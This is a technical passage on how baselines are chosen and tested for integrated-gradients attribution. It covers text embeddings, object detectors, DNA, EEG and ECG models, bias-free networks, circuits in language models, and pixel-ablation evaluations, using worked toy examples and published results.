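Completeness shows what these attributions add up to. Each $e_k$ is an ordinary function of one text, so its attributions over the features of $a$ add up to $e_k(a) - e_k(r_a)$. The same holds for $b$, which gives

$$\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} = \sum_k \big[e_k(a) - e_k(r_a)\big]\big[e_k(b) - e_k(r_b)\big]$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives four similarity scores:

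$$\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} = f(a, b) - f(a, r_b) - f(r_a, b) + f(r_a, r_b)$$

Only the first term is the score we want to explain. The other three contain a baseline, so they are zero if the baselines have zero similarity to every text. This is a much stronger requirement than the near-zero condition for a classifier, which concerns one output at one input.

An embedding of all zeros would satisfy this condition, but Möller and colleagues note that finding a text with such an embedding is not trivial. They use a sequence of padding tokens (filler that brings texts to equal length) as the baseline and subtract its embedding from all embeddings, which makes the baseline's embedding zero.

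Suppose the original embeddings are (3, 1) for text $a$, (2, 2) for text $b$ and (1, 0) for the padding. The score is $3 \times 2 + 1 \times 2 = 8$, and the three baseline terms are 3, 2 and 1. The attributions add up to $8 - 3 - 2 + 1 = 4$, half the score. Subtracting the padding embedding from each text's embedding gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose score is 4. The attributions now add up to the whole score, but that score is 4 instead of the original model's 8.

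For this reason, Möller and colleagues had to train the models further after the change. They also had to give up cosine similarity, the usual measure, because it divides each embedding by its length and a zero embedding has length zero. They tested the effect on sentence pairs with known similarity ratings. With cosine similarity, their best model's rank correlation with the ratings was 0.876 in the standard version and 0.859 in the adjusted one, a drop they describe as modest. But the attributions explain the plain dot product, with which the adjusted model reached only 0.826.

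*Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey, describes an approximate version that works on existing models without adjustment, and reports that its attributions correlate sufficiently with the exact ones. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) applies integrated Jacobians to CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. The paper uses separate uninformative baselines for the text and the image, and gets an attribution for every pair of a word piece and an image patch.

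Without the adjustment, the baseline terms generally remain, and the attributions explain how much more similar the two inputs are than we would expect from each one's similarity to the other's baseline. This is a sensible quantity because it discounts the similarity to $b$ of a text that resembles everything, including padding. But it isn't the similarity score, so anyone reporting the attributions as shares of the score should check how large the other three terms are.

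### Boxes and class scores

DETR, the detector that returned boxes even for a black image, gives each object a class score and four coordinates for the edges of its box. Cui and Fan point out that each has its own natural zero, which is a probability of zero for the class and the origin of the coordinate system for the box. An input that sets all of these outputs to zero would have to produce a class score of zero and a box of no size in the corner of the image. Cui and Fan consider it almost impossible to work backward from a desired output to an input that produces it.

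The zero of a coordinate is also a convention, like the zero of a temperature scale. Measuring from the centre of the image instead of the corner would change which boxes have coordinates near zero, though the detector would draw the same boxes.

Cui and Fan therefore fix the input and accept whatever outputs come with it:

1. Run the detector on a black image and record the class score and the four coordinates.
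2. Run it on the photograph and choose one output to explain, such as the right edge of the box around a cat.
3. Integrate the gradients of that output between the two inputs.
4. Interpret the attributions as explaining the difference between the two recorded values.

Suppose the right edge is at pixel 400 for the photograph and at pixel 250 for the black image. The attributions add up to 150, and positive attributions mark what moved the edge to the right. If the edge were at pixel 500 for the black image, the total would be −100. Cui and Fan use this dependence on the baseline to criticise ODAM, an earlier gradient method for detectors. ODAM reverses the signs for the right and bottom edges because it assumes that a larger object moves them outwards, but whether an edge moves outwards depends on where it was at the baseline.

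In their maps, the evidence for a box edge came from more than the object's outline. For the bottom edge of one cat's box, the upper parts of its feet mattered as well as the tips of its paws.

The procedure was tested on 1,194 photographs, with features from one of DETR's later stages. The attributions differed from the required total by 0.03 for class probabilities and by 15 to 30, presumably in pixels, for the four edges of the box. The error for the edges is noticeable, even though the test used 256 integration steps and repeated the worst cases with 2,000.

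The explained output must also exist for every input on the path. DETR always returns the same number of candidate boxes, so a program can follow one from the black image to the photograph. Other detectors, such as Faster R-CNN and FCOS, return a varying number of boxes, so the box around the cat may have no counterpart for the black image. Cui and Fan suggest explaining these detectors' internal features instead, but haven't tried it.

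### Fixing the input or fixing the output

Cui and Fan choose the input and accept whatever output the model gives for it. Letzgus and colleagues choose the output first, as the methods for neutral predictions do, and then look for a way to respect it.

A user can always choose a baseline input and run the network once to get its output, but a desired output may come from many inputs or from none. The same baseline also works for all of a model's outputs, so the explanations of a cat's class score and of the four edges of its bounding box are relative to the same image. The choice doesn't depend on units or on the origin of a coordinate system, and the user can look at the baseline and judge whether it makes sense.

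The drawback is that the output at the baseline may be of no interest. A black image has no correct box, so the box a detector predicts for it is an arbitrary result of training, especially since the image is unlike the training data. Few people would ask why a detector places the edge of a cat at pixel 400 rather than at the position it predicts for a black image.

Choosing a baseline by its output works better when the question specifies a value for that output. Suppose a model predicts that a river will rise to 5.6 metres, the town floods at 5 metres, and an engineer wants to know what accounts for the last 0.6 metres. If the baseline is a month without rain, for which the model predicts 2.1 metres, the attributions divide up 3.5 metres. A tributary that rose early may receive most of the attribution, even if another one caused the flood. As in the auction example, rescaling the attributions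 for all 3.5 metres can't recover those for the last 0.6. But the 5-metre threshold alone doesn't determine the baseline, so the engineer still has to choose among the inputs for which the model predicts 5 metres.

Möller and colleagues avoid the conflict by choosing the input and then changing the model until it outputs zero for that input. Letzgus and colleagues similarly retrain a network to predict the difference from the reference value. In both cases, the explanation describes the altered model, which may have learned to use different features from the original.

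In regression, real data often makes it possible to fix both. If a model is accurate, its output for a real case is close to the known outcome, so the engineer can use the conditions of a past flood that peaked at 5 metres as the baseline. The comparison of 2022 with 2025 worked this way because its baseline was a complete simulated year, and the output was a temperature the network could predict well. For a detector, the closest equivalent would be a second photograph in which the cat's edge is somewhere else, provided the same candidate box follows the cat in both photographs.

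## Baselines for text, graphs, sequences and hidden layers

Path attribution methods can't move gradually between words as they can between images, because no word lies halfway between "good" and "bad". But a language model first replaces each token (a word or part of a word) with a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the methods can integrate over these numbers. A token's attribution is the sum of the attributions of the numbers in its embedding. The baseline can therefore be any list of numbers, even one that isn't the embedding of a token.

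### The all-zero embedding

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended an all-zero embedding as the baseline for text. They reasoned that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so a completely unimportant word would have a norm of zero. They admitted that this baseline, unlike a black image, isn't a valid input, since no word has that embedding.

It gave sensible results on a network that predicts what type of answer a question asks for. The attributions highlighted "how many" and "total number" as signs of a numeric answer. People already used the first as a rule, but the second was new to them. The attributions also showed that the network mistakenly took the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

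The argument about norms has a gap, though. Even if unimportant words have short vectors, a network need not treat every short vector as unimportant. Many current language models also rescale vectors to a standard length before using them:

$$v \mapsto \frac{v}{\sqrt{\mathrm{mean}(v^2) + \varepsilon}}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose the entries of an embedding are typically about 0.02 and $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-6}$. On the way from zero to the word, the rescaled vector reaches 71% of its standard length at $\alpha = 0.05$ and 89% at $\alpha = 0.1$. Most of the change happens in the first tenth of the path, where only about a tenth of evenly spaced integration steps fall. The effect is weaker in a real model, because the original vector also bypasses the rescaling and reaches later layers directly.

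### Padding, mask and average tokens

Two special tokens, padding and mask, are common alternatives. Models such as BERT learn by guessing the words behind mask tokens.

Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues for the mask token because training doesn't determine where the padding embedding lies, so it could be close to a word with a specific meaning. The mask token has stood in for many different words, so ideally it is no closer to one than to another. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, also prefer the mask token, but they suspect that training does change the padding embedding. Whether it does depends on the model. In either case, models normally ignore padding, so a text made of padding that the model processes is unlike its usual input.

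Sinha Roy and Kundu compared the output of their model for baselines of different lengths:

| Baseline | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mask tokens | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| All padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

They conclude that the mask token meets the near-zero condition better. This is true for longer texts. But an output of 1.36 can't be a probability, and if the outputs are logits, a value near zero doesn't mean a probability near zero.

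A third option is the average embedding of all tokens, which doesn't belong to any word either. A plain average over the vocabulary gives a rare surname as much weight as "the", while an average over running text gives common words most of the weight.

To see what these choices change, suppose a model just adds up one number per word: 0.2 for "the", 0.5 for "film", 0.2 for "was" and 2 for "good". The average token has 0.2 and the mask token 0.4.

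| Baseline | the | film | was | good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Average token | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Mask token | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The words keep the same ranking by attribution because every word's attribution shifts by the same amount, but "the" and "was" change from counting toward a positive review to counting against it. If words interact, as in "not good", the ranking can change too.

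### One word at a time

Enguehard also objected to the path. Integrated gradients moves all words away from the baseline together, so a sentence partway along the path can mean something quite different from the original. Sequential Integrated Gradients gives each word its own baseline, which is the original sentence with only that word masked, so the path changes only that word.

The table shows how far the predicted probability fell, for models that classify film reviews as positive or negative, when Enguehard masked the 20% of words with the highest attributions. A larger fall is better.

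| Dataset | Model | Integrated gradients, padding | Integrated gradients, mask | Sequential, padding | Sequential, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | BERT | 0.235 | 0.345 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| | DistilBERT | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.466 | 0.473 |
| | RoBERTa | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.398 | 0.440 |
| IMDB | BERT | 0.117 | 0.302 | 0.352 | 0.364 |
| | DistilBERT | 0.186 | 0.534 | 0.585 | 0.564 |
| | RoBERTa | 0.169 | 0.441 | 0.291 | 0.404 |

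For ordinary integrated gradients, replacing padding with the mask token improved the score in every row and more than doubled it on IMDB. The sequential method depended less on the baseline in every row, though its score for RoBERTa on IMDB still rose from 0.291 to 0.404. The measure itself masks words, so it may favour a baseline made of mask tokens.

The sequential method is a roundabout way of masking one word at a time. By completeness, the attributions of the numbers representing a word add up to the output for the full sentence minus the output with that word masked. Two runs of the model give this difference exactly, with no integral. Enguehard then divides all the scores in a sentence by the same number, which doesn't change their order. As with the sum capped at 1, if either "wonderful" or "brilliant" alone is enough for the top score, neither gets any attribution.

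The scores also don't add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the original sentence and a fully masked one. For BERT on SST2, the total was off by 4.82, compared with 0.30 for integrated gradients with the same 50 steps. The sequential method needs a separate integral for each word, and Enguehard reports that 2,000 IMDB reviews took about five days with BERT.

Sinha Roy and Kundu kept a path that changes all words but moved its intermediate points close to the embeddings of real words. With a mask baseline, their method scored 0.389 on the same measure for DistilBERT and SST2, compared with 0.248 for integrated gradients. That 0.248 is almost the same as Enguehard's result with padding, but Enguehard got 0.445 for integrated gradients with the mask token, so the mask baseline may explain most of the improvement. The median gap between the sum of their attributions and the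 total that completeness requires was also large, at 15% to 31% depending on the model and dataset.

### Markers, positions and length

A text baseline usually keeps some parts of the input. For a translation network, Sundararajan and colleagues set all token embeddings to zero except those of the start-of-sentence and end-of-sentence markers. The attributions then matched words with their translations, such as "morgen" with "morning".

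A marker that stays in the baseline gets zero attribution, which makes sense for a token that occurs in every sentence and carries no information about its content. Removing a marker can also break the model. BERT classifiers typically compute their prediction from the output at the start marker's position, and BERT's separator divides a question from the passage containing its answer. For this reason, Sinha Roy and Kundu never masked the separator in their tests.

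Positions are also part of the input, since a transformer has no other source of information about word order. If the baseline had no positions, each token's attribution would mix the effects of the word and its place in the sentence. Keeping the positions also keeps the length of the text, so length receives no attribution, even if the model has learned to predict negative sentiment more often for long reviews. The outputs for mask baselines of different lengths suggest that length affects some models.

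### Large language models

Most large language models predict the next token and have no mask token. For such models, Enguehard recommends padding, and Sinha Roy and Kundu recommend zeros or padding. But GPT-2, for example, has no padding token, and people often use its end-of-text token instead. That token carries information because it marks the start of a new document.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) solves this by training Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model that learns to restore texts in which random tokens have been replaced by mask tokens. The share of masked tokens varies between none and all, so its training includes the fully masked baseline. BERT's training hides only about 15% of the tokens, so a fully masked sentence is unusual even for BERT.

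Training with a mask token solves the problem at the baseline but not along the path, because each token in training is either present or masked, never partway between the two embeddings. The mask token also has to be included from the start of training, so this doesn't help anyone who wants to explain an existing next-token model.

### Molecules and graphs

The input to a graph network is a set of nodes, such as atoms, and the connections between them. In the drug-screening network of the 2017 paper, each atom has a list of features for its type, and each pair of atoms has a list for the type of bond or the distance between them. The baseline sets both lists to zero. If only the atom features were zero, the baseline would still contain the molecule's bonds and distances, and the attributions would leave out their contribution to the prediction.

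The zero baseline was good enough to reveal a design fault in a related network. Several atoms in the same molecule got identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. The network didn't properly combine information about atoms and pairs of atoms, so it couldn't distinguish atoms of the same type that had the same number of each kind of bond.

But an atom whose type is all zeros is no more valid than an all-zero word. An atom's features contain a 1 for its type, such as carbon, and a 0 for every other type, so the training data never include an atom with no type. The network's output for such atoms is therefore partly arbitrary. This is easy to see with DNA, which has a similar encoding.

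### Shuffled DNA

A network for DNA sequences usually takes four numbers per position, one for each of the bases A, C, G and T. The number for the base that is present is 1 and the others are 0. Suppose that at one position, A adds 5 to the output and each of the other bases adds 3. A second, otherwise identical network adds a constant 3 instead, plus 2 if the base is A. The two networks give the same output for every real sequence, because each position has exactly one base. But with an all-zero baseline, an A at that position gets an attribution of 5 in the first network and 2 in the second.

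Averaging over real bases removes the ambiguity. If all four are equally common at that position in the baselines, the average contribution is 3.5 in the first network, so an A gets $5 - 3.5 = 1.5$. In the second network, the average contribution is 0.5, so an A again gets $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$.

Genomics researchers often use shuffled copies of the input sequence as baselines. Each copy has the same number of every base, so the attributions reflect the order of the bases rather than their proportions, such as a high share of G and C. Some shuffling methods also preserve the number of each pair of neighbouring bases. This matters in human DNA, where a C followed by a G is much rarer than expected by chance, so a simple shuffle would create too many of these pairs.

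A shuffled copy can still contain a meaningful pattern by chance, so it is safer to average over many shuffled copies. Shuffling is also the wrong choice for explaining the effect of composition. If a network responds only to the share of G and C, every shuffled copy gives the same output as the original, and the attributions add up to zero.

### Brain waves

An EEG, a recording of brain waves, has no obvious equivalent of a black image. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (Šarčević and Frid, 2026) describes two possible baselines. An all-zero input represents a complete absence of signal, while random noise with the mean and variance of the training data has a realistic amplitude but no rhythm. The study had recordings from 140 people, and its network distinguishes people with depression from healthy people using two-second segments from 19 electrodes.

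They report that the ranking of the electrodes was reasonably stable between baselines. However, their results section describes comparing zeros with baselines specific to each person and doesn't mention noise, so it isn't clear what they compared. They also discarded the signs of the attributions and averaged them over time. Averaging over time hides differences in timing, and the timing of the attributions was unstable across people and training runs.

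A second result may depend on the baseline. The electrode ranking from integrated gradients correlated at 0.93 with the one from Grad-CAM, but the rankings from DeepSHAP, an approximate Shapley method, correlated at only 0.36 to 0.44 with those from other methods. Šarčević and Frid attribute the disagreement to the methods' different assumptions, but the baselines also differed, because DeepSHAP used 40 random training segments as references. Mamalakis and colleagues warned against comparing methods that use different baselines.

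### Heartbeats

A living heart never produces a flat electrocardiogram (ECG), so *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie, 2026) uses a recording of the same kind of signal at rest as its baseline. Cardiologists also compare ECGs with a resting recording. The paper's network uses three ECG signals to recognise which of seven activities, from sitting to running, a person is doing, and it was right in 98.5% of cases.

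Two recordings can start at different points in the heartbeat, however. Suppose a target segment is (0, 0, 1, 0) and the resting segment is (0, 1, 0, 0). Both contain the same beat, but the difference is (0, −1, 1, 0), so two of the four samples can get attributions for a change that didn't happen. Getnet and colleagues solve this in three steps:

1. Estimate the length of one heartbeat in the resting segment.
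2. Shift the resting segment by each possible amount up to that length, and multiply it sample by sample with the target.
3. Add up the products for each shift, and use the shifted segment with the largest sum (ignoring its sign) as the baseline.

In the example, the correct shift gives a sum of 1 and the others give 0. The aligned baseline is then identical to the target. The method corrects for differences in starting point but not in heart rate. If the heart beats every 0.9 seconds at rest and every 0.5 seconds during a run, no shift can line up more than an occasional beat.

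The attributions were low for the tall spike of each heartbeat (the QRS complex) and high for the smaller P and T waves before and after it. Getnet and colleagues say this is because the spike is robust to exercise. The alignment may also contribute. The tall spikes dominate the sum of products, so the best shift places them on top of each other, which makes the difference from the baseline small at the spikes and the attributions small too. The study doesn't include a comparison with a zero baseline, which could have helped to separate these explanations.

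### Networks without biases

In some networks, a zero input gives a zero output by design. Most layers multiply their inputs by weights and add constants called biases. Without biases, a ReLU network satisfies

$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x) \quad \text{for all } \alpha \geq 0$$

Doubling the input doubles the output of every layer, and a ReLU doesn't interfere because $\mathrm{ReLU}(2z) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives $f(0) = 0$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_i$ gives

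$$\alpha\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x) = \alpha\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

Dividing by $\alpha$ shows that the gradient is the same everywhere on the line from zero to $x$, except at zero itself. The average gradient in the formula for integrated gradients is therefore just the gradient at the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = x_i\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

Take $f = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ at the input (2, 1). The output is $9 - 3 = 6$ and the gradient is (5, −4). The attributions are 10 and −4, which add up to 6.

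This shortcut fails when the network has a bias. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ at $x = 2$, input times gradient is 2, but the output rises only from 0 to 1, so integrated gradients gives 1. The flat stretch in the one-variable network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ exists only because of its biases.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, proved this result and a more general one. If scaling the input by $\alpha$ scales the output by $\alpha^k$, integrated gradients from a zero baseline equals input times gradient divided by $k$. For $x_1x_2$, where $k = 2$, this gives each input an attribution of 1/2 at (1, 1).

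They then trained three ImageNet networks with and without biases. The last two columns show how much input times gradient differed from integrated gradients, which they approximated numerically:

| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without | Difference with biases | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
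| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points, but an attribution takes one gradient instead of the about 128 that integrated gradients needed to converge. The speedup matters most for training that uses attributions. Hesse and colleagues estimate that training ResNet-50 with expected gradients and 32 baselines per example would take about 130 times as long as with their method.

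On small samples of medical survey data, models trained with expected gradients needed about 32 baselines to match the accuracy of models trained with the paper's own method. With more baselines, expected gradients did slightly better. The paper's explanation is that its own method uses a fixed zero baseline and models without bias terms.

In a classifier, a zero input also makes all the logits zero, so the zero baseline is neutral in the sense that every class has the same probability. But this follows from the architecture and would be true whatever zero represented, even a fatal blood sugar level.

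The result also covers only some architectures. It allows ReLUs and common kinds of pooling, but an ordinary transformer has softmax attention and rescaling layers, so removing its biases isn't enough for the result to apply.

### Removing parts of an image

With a vision transformer, another way to represent absence is to leave out parts of the image. The model cuts the image into patches, often of 16 by 16 pixels, and processes them as a list of tokens with their positions. The list can have any length, so it doesn't have to include every patch. Convolutional networks don't allow this because they need a full grid of pixels.

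In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain and colleagues (2022) found that blacking out parts of an image pushed a convolutional network towards unrelated classes, because the black areas acted as evidence for those classes. Dropping the patches from a vision transformer's input avoided most of this bias.

Dropping patches from a vision transformer's input actually removes them, as cooperative game theory assumes. This suits Shapley methods, which need outputs for images with some parts missing. It is less useful for integrated gradients, which also needs the images in between, because a patch can't be partly dropped. So a path method still needs a baseline value for each patch.

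Vision transformers raise another problem in their later layers. Many of them add a class token, an extra vector that collects information from the patches and is used to compute the output. At the input, the class token is the same for every image, so it gets no attribution. After the first layer, it contains information from the patches. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (Cui and Fan, 2026) points out that integrated gradients in later layers therefore assigns part of the output to the class token, and that this part is hard to divide among individual patches. If the model computes its output from the class token alone, all the attribution at the last layer goes to that token.

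### Baselines for hidden layers

Researchers often want to know how much an internal part of a network contributed to the output. They can treat a hidden layer's activations as the input to the remaining layers and apply integrated gradients there. The baseline is then a set of activations, which nobody can judge by looking at them. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post about attribution between layers, discusses using zero or the average over the training data, and finds no principled reason to choose either.

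Using the average as the baseline can make attributions inconsistent between layers. Suppose a unit is equally likely to receive −1 or 1 and applies a ReLU. Its average input is 0, for which it outputs 0, but its average output is 0.5. Attributions from the average input therefore explain the unit's output relative to 0, while the next layer's attributions use a baseline of 0.5 for the same unit, so the credit doesn't match from one layer to the next.

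A zero baseline has the same problem with sigmoid units, which output 0.5 for an input of 0. If a layer's bias is treated as an extra activation, a zero baseline also sets it to zero, although it is on for every real input.

Despite this, Apollo Research favours integrated gradients for measuring how strongly the features of one layer affect those of the next, partly because it needs less compute. With 1,000 features in each layer, replacing them one pair at a time takes a million runs of the network, while integrated gradients with 50 steps takes 50,000. In the discussion below the post, a sceptic questions why the gradient at zero or at the average should matter, and would rather give up completeness.

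In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) choose a baseline that removes one concept from the activations. They train a linear classifier to distinguish the activations for images with the concept, such as stripes, from those for other images. The direction in which the classifier's score rises fastest represents the concept. They move the activations backwards along this direction to get the baseline. Since nothing else changes, the method attributes the whole change in output to the concept.

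They also use a baseline with a neutral prediction. For the last layer of a two-class network, the concept's attribution is then

$$\cos^2(\phi)\,(p - 0.5)$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability and $\phi$ is the angle between the concept's direction and the one the network uses for its decision. If $p$ is 0.9 and the angle is 60 degrees, the concept gets $0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.1$. The rest of the change belongs to other directions. The two baselines can therefore give the same concept very different credit.

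Moving far along a concept's direction can also produce activations that no image would cause. In a language model, taking the baseline from a real text is often easier.

### A pair of prompts

To find out how a language model chooses between "is" and "are", we can give it the prompt "The dog" and take the baseline activations from "The dogs". The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that every activation has a counterpart.

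The explained output is usually the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are", so that anything that makes both verbs more likely cancels out. Suppose these logits are 4 and 7 for "The dogs", and 7 and 4 for "The dog". The difference then changes from −3 to 3 when "The dog" replaces "The dogs".

Suppose the model uses two internal features. The number feature $a$ is 1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one. The animal feature $b$ is 1 for an animal and 0 for anything else. The logit difference is $a(1 + 2b)$, which is 3 for "The dog". The table shows integrated gradients for four baselines, where the average assumes that half the subjects are singular and half are animals:

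| Source of the baseline | $a$ and $b$ | Logit difference at the baseline | Attribution to number | Attribution to animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The dogs" | −1 and 1 | −3 | 6 | 0 |
| "The rock" | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Zero | 0 and 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average activations | 0 and 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Only the contrast with "The dogs" isolates the subject's number. The contrast with "The rock" gives number no credit, because both subjects are singular. The zero and average baselines mix the two questions.

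### Circuits

A circuit is a part of a network that can do a certain task on its own, such as choosing between "is" and "are". Researchers often find circuits by computing attributions for a network's internal parts and keeping the parts whose attributions are above a threshold. In the example, if they keep every feature with at least a quarter of the total attribution, the circuit they find in the same model contains only the number feature when the baseline is "The dogs" or the average, only the animal feature when it is "The rock", and both features when it is zero.

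Edge attribution patching does this for the connections between components. For a connection from component $u$ to a later component $v$, it multiplies the difference in $u$'s output between the two prompts by the gradient of the explained output with respect to $v$'s input. The product approximates the effect of replacing what $u$ sends to $v$ under one prompt with what it sends under the other. The method takes the gradient at only one of the prompts, so it misses connections where the output has levelled off.

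Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore averaged the gradient over several points between the prompts. If $e$ and $e'$ are the token embeddings of the original and the contrasting prompt, and $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ for them, the score is, apart from its sign,

$$(z_u - z'_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L}{\partial v}\Big(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\Big)$$

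where $L$ is the explained output and $\partial L/\partial v$ is the gradient with respect to $v$'s input. They tested the circuits by disabling all the connections outside them, and those from the averaged gradient reproduced the full model's behaviour better. The path is straight in the embeddings but usually curved in the hidden layers, so the scores of the connections need not add up to the change in output.

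*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) looks for circuits made of features that people can interpret. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that express a layer's activations in terms of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The baseline for each feature is its value under the contrasting prompt when prompts come in pairs, and zero for single texts without a natural contrast.

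Zero is a better baseline for these features than for ordinary activations, because it means that a feature is inactive, and most of these features are inactive on most texts. The choice of baseline still affects which features are included in the circuit. For example, a feature that detects the subject of a sentence would be about equally active for "The dog" and "The dogs". It would get almost no attribution if one prompt were the baseline for the other, but it could get a lot with a baseline of zero.

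## How baseline choices are tested

Nobody has an independent record of what a network used to reach its output. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* includes a photograph of a goldfinch for which integrated gradients highlighted the green background. The network may recognise goldfinches partly by the greenery around them, or the highlighting may come from the black baseline, which favours bright pixels over dark ones. The heatmap looks the same in both cases. Researchers therefore test baselines indirectly, so a poor result can come from a flaw in the test as well as from the baseline.

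### Removing the highest-ranked pixels

The usual test is ablation, which means removing features and watching the output:

1. Compute the attributions from the baseline and rank the pixels by them.
2. Replace the top few percent of the pixels with a value that is meant to carry no information.
3. Run the network on the altered image and record how far the output has fallen.
4. Repeat with more pixels, and compare the results with those for a random ranking.

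If the model's confidence in "goldfinch" falls from 95% to 60% after the top-ranked 10% of pixels are removed, those pixels matter to the prediction. A faster drop is supposed to indicate a better baseline.

In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee ran this test on 1,000 correctly classified photographs. They removed pixels either by replacing them with a mean value or by blurring them. Averaging over baselines drawn from training photographs or from uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when they removed pixels by blurring.

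Much of a pixel's value can be predicted from its neighbours, so another test covered a whole box around the centre of mass of the attributions. All the baselines scored about the same, and only slightly better than random noise. This test is nearly useless for comparing baselines because objects tend to be in the middle of a photograph, where the centre of mass of a random map also tends to be.

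Sturmfels and colleagues also doubted whether their own comparison was fair. They used 500 samples for every baseline, but a constant image needs fewer samples than a distribution to give stable attributions. They chose the strengths of the blur and the Gaussian noise somewhat arbitrarily.

### Removal needs a baseline of its own

The value inserted in the second step also stands in for an absent pixel. In a linear model with coefficients $w_i$, integrated gradients from the baseline $x'$ gives pixel $i$ the attribution $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. Replacing the pixel with the value $r_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$. If the test inserts the baseline values, the two expressions are identical, so this baseline produces the ranking that lowers the output fastest, whether or not its values represent absence.

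Suppose the output is $2 + x_1 - 2x_2$, and the image has a bright pixel $x_1 = 0.9$ and a dark pixel $x_2 = 0.2$. Each baseline picks one pixel to remove first:

| Baseline | Attributions | Pixel removed first | Fall in output, black inserted | Fall in output, white inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.9 and −0.4 | Bright | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| White | −0.1 and 1.6 | Dark | −0.4 | 1.6 |

Each baseline wins the test that inserts its own colour. In the other test, removing its top pixel makes the output rise.

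The same effect may have helped the best-scoring baselines in the test with 1,000 photographs. In a linear model, averaging over training photographs gives the same attributions as using their mean as the baseline, so a test that inserts mean values favours this averaging. Uniform noise averages to mid-grey, which is usually close to the mean of a set of photographs. The good result for blurring also fits the pattern. Deep networks aren't linear, so the advantage won't be exact. Sturmfels and colleagues suspected something similar and wondered whether uniform noise would do even better in a test that inserts uniform noise, but they left the experiment to others.

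Tests that don't single out the top pixels can have the same problem. Sarpong and Commey describe infidelity, which measures how well the attributions predict the change in output under random perturbations of the input. For integrated gradients, the average gradient along the path can serve as the predicted slope. In the one-variable network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at the input 2, a baseline of 0 gives an average gradient of 1/2. This correctly predicts that lowering the input by 2 lowers the output by 1, but wrongly predicts that lowering it by 1 lowers the output by 0.5, when the output doesn't change. A baseline of 1.5 gives an average gradient of 0, which correctly predicts no change for the smaller step but misses the fall of 1 for the larger step. The size of the perturbations therefore determines whether nearby or distant baselines look better.

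### How much the scores depend on the baseline

A more recent measure, DiffID, is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. Insertion adds pixels in order of importance, often to a blurred image, and deletion removes them from the photograph. For a ResNet18 network on ImageNet, integrated gradients with a black baseline had an insertion score of 0.256 and a deletion score of 0.097, for a DiffID of 0.159.

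In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim and colleagues propose a path that adds the broad structure of an image before the fine detail. They measured DiffID for three paths and three baselines, using the same kind of network and 500 ImageNet photographs:

| Path | Black image | Mean colour | Blurred input | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (integrated gradients) | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
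| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

Switching from a black to a blurred baseline almost doubles the score of integrated gradients. Kim and colleagues conclude that their path is less sensitive to the baseline. In the table, their path leads the straight line by 0.189 with a black baseline but by only 0.010 with a blurred one, so most of its lead comes from the black baseline. With a mean-colour baseline, Guided Integrated Gradients scores highest.

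In their main comparison, Kim and colleagues used a black baseline for integrated gradients and a blurred one for Blur Integrated Gradients. For this network, Blur Integrated Gradients scored 0.312, close to the 0.304 that integrated gradients scored on a straight path from a blurred image. Much of the apparent advantage of Blur Integrated Gradients could therefore come from where its path starts. The improvement in integrated gradients with other baselines is more believable because Kim and colleagues are promoting a rival method and had no reason to make integrated gradients look good.

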